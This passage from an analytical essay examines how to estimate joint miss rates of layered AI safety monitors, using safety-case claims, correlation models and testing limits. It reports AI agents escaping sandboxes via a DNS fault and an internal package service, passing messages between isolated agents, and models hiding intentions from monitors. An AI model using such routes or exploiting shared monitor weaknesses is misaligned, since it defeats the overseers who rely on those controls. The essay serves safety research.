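The objection is correct about correlations measured on ordinary cases. In Zanolini's payment experiment, those correlations didn't predict which monitors an attack would fool together, but a shared source did. An adversary can exploit only the weaknesses that exist, so it still helps to find out whether one weakness defeats every layer or an attacker needs several at once. An attacker who needs several has to search longer, and every failed attempt risks an alarm. Two of Dung and Mai's conditions, early deception and collusion, are also about intelligent adversaries.

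This reply is weaker against an adversary who can search for weaknesses in private copies of the layers, because that search triggers no alarms. A safety claim then has to be about how much effort and knowledge an attack takes, since the attacker chooses which inputs the layers receive.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through n layers:

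L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, L is 2.5% over 25 attempts. If their failures are correlated and their joint miss rate is 2.8%, as in the earlier beta-binomial example, L is 51%. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but targets differ and attackers learn, so L isn't a reliable upper or lower limit.

The paper calls it conservative to give every layer the average failure rate, because for a given average the product is largest when all the rates are equal. The estimate is conservative only if the layers fail independently. Two layers that fail 2% and 18% of the time have an average failure rate of 10%, which gives an estimated joint rate of 1%. If the worse layer fails whenever the better one does, the actual joint rate is 2%.

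### Four claims about a stack

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When it relies on several layers, it can make at least four claims about their joint miss rate, each of which assumes more than the one before. Suppose two monitors each miss 30 of 3,000 harmful test cases and have no misses in common:

| Claim | Joint miss rate | What it assumes about the layers |
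|---|---|---|
| The stack is at least as good as its best layer | Below 1.4% | Neither layer interferes with the other |
| The stack does as well as it did in a joint test | Below 0.1% | The test ran the stack as deployed |
| The layers fail independently except for common causes, with an allowance of 0.05% | 0.06% | The allowance is large enough |
| The layers fail independently | 0.01% | Nothing links their misses |

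The first two figures are upper limits at 95% confidence. The other two are estimates calculated as if each monitor's measured miss rate of 1% were exact. All four depend on the assumption that real harmful cases resemble the tested ones.

The first claim requires testing only one layer. But even this claim can fail if one layer changes what the next one receives. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stacks let slightly more attacks through than its best safeguard did alone.

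The second claim requires running every layer on the same cases. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so about 3,000 cases without a joint miss support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. A claim of below 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases. If one joint miss occurs, the 0.1% claim takes about 4,700 cases.

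The cases also have to be different enough from each other. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 cases by writing 30 versions of each of 100 scenarios, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By Kish's formula, these cases give about as much information as 194 independent ones, which is only enough to support a claim that the joint miss rate is below about 1.5%. Adding more cases also doesn't help measure the miss rate for kinds of harm that the test leaves out. If these kinds make up 5% of real harmful cases and every layer misses them, the true joint miss rate is at least 5%.

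The third claim splits joint misses into those with a common cause and those that coincide by chance. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the LHC particle accelerator, describes the calculation for two barriers. If q_cc is the chance that a common cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure rates when it doesn't, then

P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂

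In the table, the common cause accounts for five-sixths of the total even though it occurs only once in 2,000 cases. A developer who uses this claim needs a list of possible common causes and evidence of how often each occurs, including ones nobody has noticed yet. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers were off for some traffic for eleven months before the company found out. The allowance also has to cover differences in difficulty.

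It can be hard to tell which causes of failure layers share. Yang points out that in Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, which pair of safeguards seemed to share a mechanism depended on how successful attacks were labelled. Layers run by separate organizations may also share causes. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organizations could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model. Ghanem says that choosing another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the model family, but much of the training data may still be the same.

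*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots, illustrates the difference between the third and fourth claims. Multiplying the layers' bypass rates gives 0.045%, which the paper labels an idealized best case. It then allows for correlation with

P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1 − ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

where ρ runs from 0 to 1. This is better than reporting only the product, but ρ isn't the error correlation φ, and using φ in its place can give a much lower figure than is safe. For five monitors that each miss 10%, a ρ of 0.4 gives 0.04%. The beta-binomial model with a φ of 0.4 gives 1.5%, about 37 times as much.

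*CivicShield* also argues that correlation should be low because its layers come from five different fields and use different features of the input. That may reduce some shared weaknesses, but the same cases can still be hard for monitors that use different features.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

To show that two monitors with 1% miss rates fail independently, a tester has to establish that their joint miss rate is close to 0.01%. In 3,000 cases, the expected number of joint misses is 0.3 at that rate and 1.8 at 0.06%. Even at 0.06%, there is a 17% chance of seeing no joint misses, so the test in the table can't separate the third claim from the fourth. A test with 30,000 cases could come closer to separating them, but it would also measure the joint miss rate directly, so the tester wouldn't need to multiply the individual rates.

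Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators and engineers wanted some aircraft software to fail less than once in a billion hours. Running one copy for that long would take more than 100,000 years. Developers hoped to avoid such tests by combining several less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli replied that confirming independence at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. They also thought the arguments for assuming independence without testing it were too weak, especially after experiments such as Knight and Leveson's.

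For AI monitors, computing time is less of an obstacle, since a developer can run a classifier on millions of cases. Collecting millions of realistic harmful cases that differ in ways that matter is much harder. Confirming the one-in-ten-billion failure rate in Dung and Mai's example would take about 30 billion such cases. Developers also update monitors often, and each new version needs new evidence.

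A tester can save effort on an expensive second layer, such as human review, by showing it only the cases that the first layer missed. If the first layer misses 1% of 30,000 cases, the second has to judge about 300. Multiplying the first layer's miss rate by the second layer's miss rate on those cases gives a valid estimate of the combined miss rate, however correlated the layers' failures are. The tester still needs just as many harmful cases to start with.

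### A layer that might be perfect

One kind of multiplication doesn't require two layers to fail independently. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), by Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby, describes it for a system that either of two channels can bring to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certainly has some faults, while channel B is so simple that careful analysis might show it has none.

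If B is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, the worst possibility is that B fails whenever A does. The system's failure rate is therefore at most

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Whether B is perfect depends on its design, not on which case arrives. Once A's failure rate is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A fails on a random case. If A fails on 1% of cases and there is a 5% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a random case is at most 0.05%.

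The two numbers are rarely known exactly, and doubts about one can be linked to doubts about the other. For example, both channels might follow the same mistaken description of what counts as harmful. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability c that something like this makes both channels useless. The limit then becomes c plus (1 − c) times the product. If c is 0.1%, the limit rises from 0.05% to about 0.15%, most of which comes from c.

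The argument is particularly attractive against adversaries. Even if an attacker can beat A every time, the attack must still get past B, so the chance that both monitors fail is at most 5%, however intelligent the attacker is.

The simple rule layer in Yang's study can't be channel B, at least if its task is to catch harmful actions. It missed more than 13% of them, so it is certainly imperfect and gets no credit under the formula. No list of text patterns is likely to qualify for such a broad task, because engineers have no exact definition of "harmful" to check the rules against.

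A rule engine with a narrower task is a better candidate. A program that blocks every payment to an account missing from the supplier records has an exact task and could be short enough for people to verify completely. Its perfection would cover only that task. If someone has changed the supplier records, the program will approve a fraudulent payment while working as specified. Ghanem describes the same limit for deterministic tools and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software. They can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, but checking software against a specification won't reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

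The narrower task also limits how much the layer can improve the whole stack. Suppose the possibly perfect rule covers 60% of harmful cases, and monitor A misses 1% whether or not the rule covers the case. The overall miss rate is then at most

0.6 × 0.05% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.43%

An attacker who knows what the rule covers will use the other 40% of cases, where the miss rate is 1%.

A rule that looks exact and simple, such as cutting an AI system off from the internet, can be complicated to implement, so people need to verify the implementation too. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a supposedly isolated training environment sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses.

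### How developers treat dependence between layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers: model alignment, sandboxing (which limits what a model can reach), safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert people who can intervene, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

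OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment, classifiers and monitoring matter more once staff use a model for ordinary work outside isolation. A safety case that gave all four layers full credit at every stage would therefore rely on some protections at stages where they are weak.

OpenAI also recognizes one way that layers can depend on each other. It tests how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. For example, it says a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A misaligned model that hides its intentions would defeat the alignment layer and also weaken the monitoring layer.

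Its incidents provide clearer examples of common causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used an internal software package service both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet. This defeated two kinds of isolation, and testing each kind separately could easily have missed the connection.

In the September incident, isolation failed to prevent the behaviour, but the monitor detected it within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, though OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* warns that a barrier can be fully independent and still act too late. OpenAI later added blocks at two layers that it describes as independent of each other.

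OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that addresses the delay by halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, model output stops. This handles a common cause of failure well, because a broken safeguard interrupts the model instead of leaving it unprotected. But the system can't help when the monitors all miss the same problem, because then nobody decides to stop the job.

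OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages of internal monitoring: probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has testers try to evade it. On containment, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents built from its strongest models attacked the boundaries, escaped hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. Such attacks can reveal connections between layers that tests of each layer alone would miss. They are better evidence for the second claim in the table than a list of layers, provided OpenAI counts how often an attack gets through every layer.

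The accounts of these systems give times, procedures and examples, but the Japanese report on the four layers gives no joint miss rate, no allowance for common-cause failures and no estimate of how often monitoring fails once isolation has failed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It still calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so developers will need some way to handle dependence between failures before they can measure it well.

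Anthropic also describes its overall risk in words. The summary of its February 2026 risk report lists the safeguards against each threat and rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic addresses one important dependence in its argument about sabotage. It claims that tests found no dangerous goals, and separately that the model couldn't have undermined those tests. But the summary gives no figure for how often the safeguards fail together. Anthropic's later four-step argument about repeated misbehaviour is more explicit about what each step depends on, though it also uses words instead of probabilities.

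*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, avoids multiplying the failure rates of separate layers. It describes a hypothetical developer who hires people to attack the complete set of safeguards and measures how much effort they need to get past it. The developer then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much requiring that effort would reduce misuse. The measurement already includes the effect of any dependence between safeguards, because the attackers face all of them at once. The result still depends on whether the hired attackers are as skilled and persistent as real ones, and on whether the model correctly predicts who would give up.
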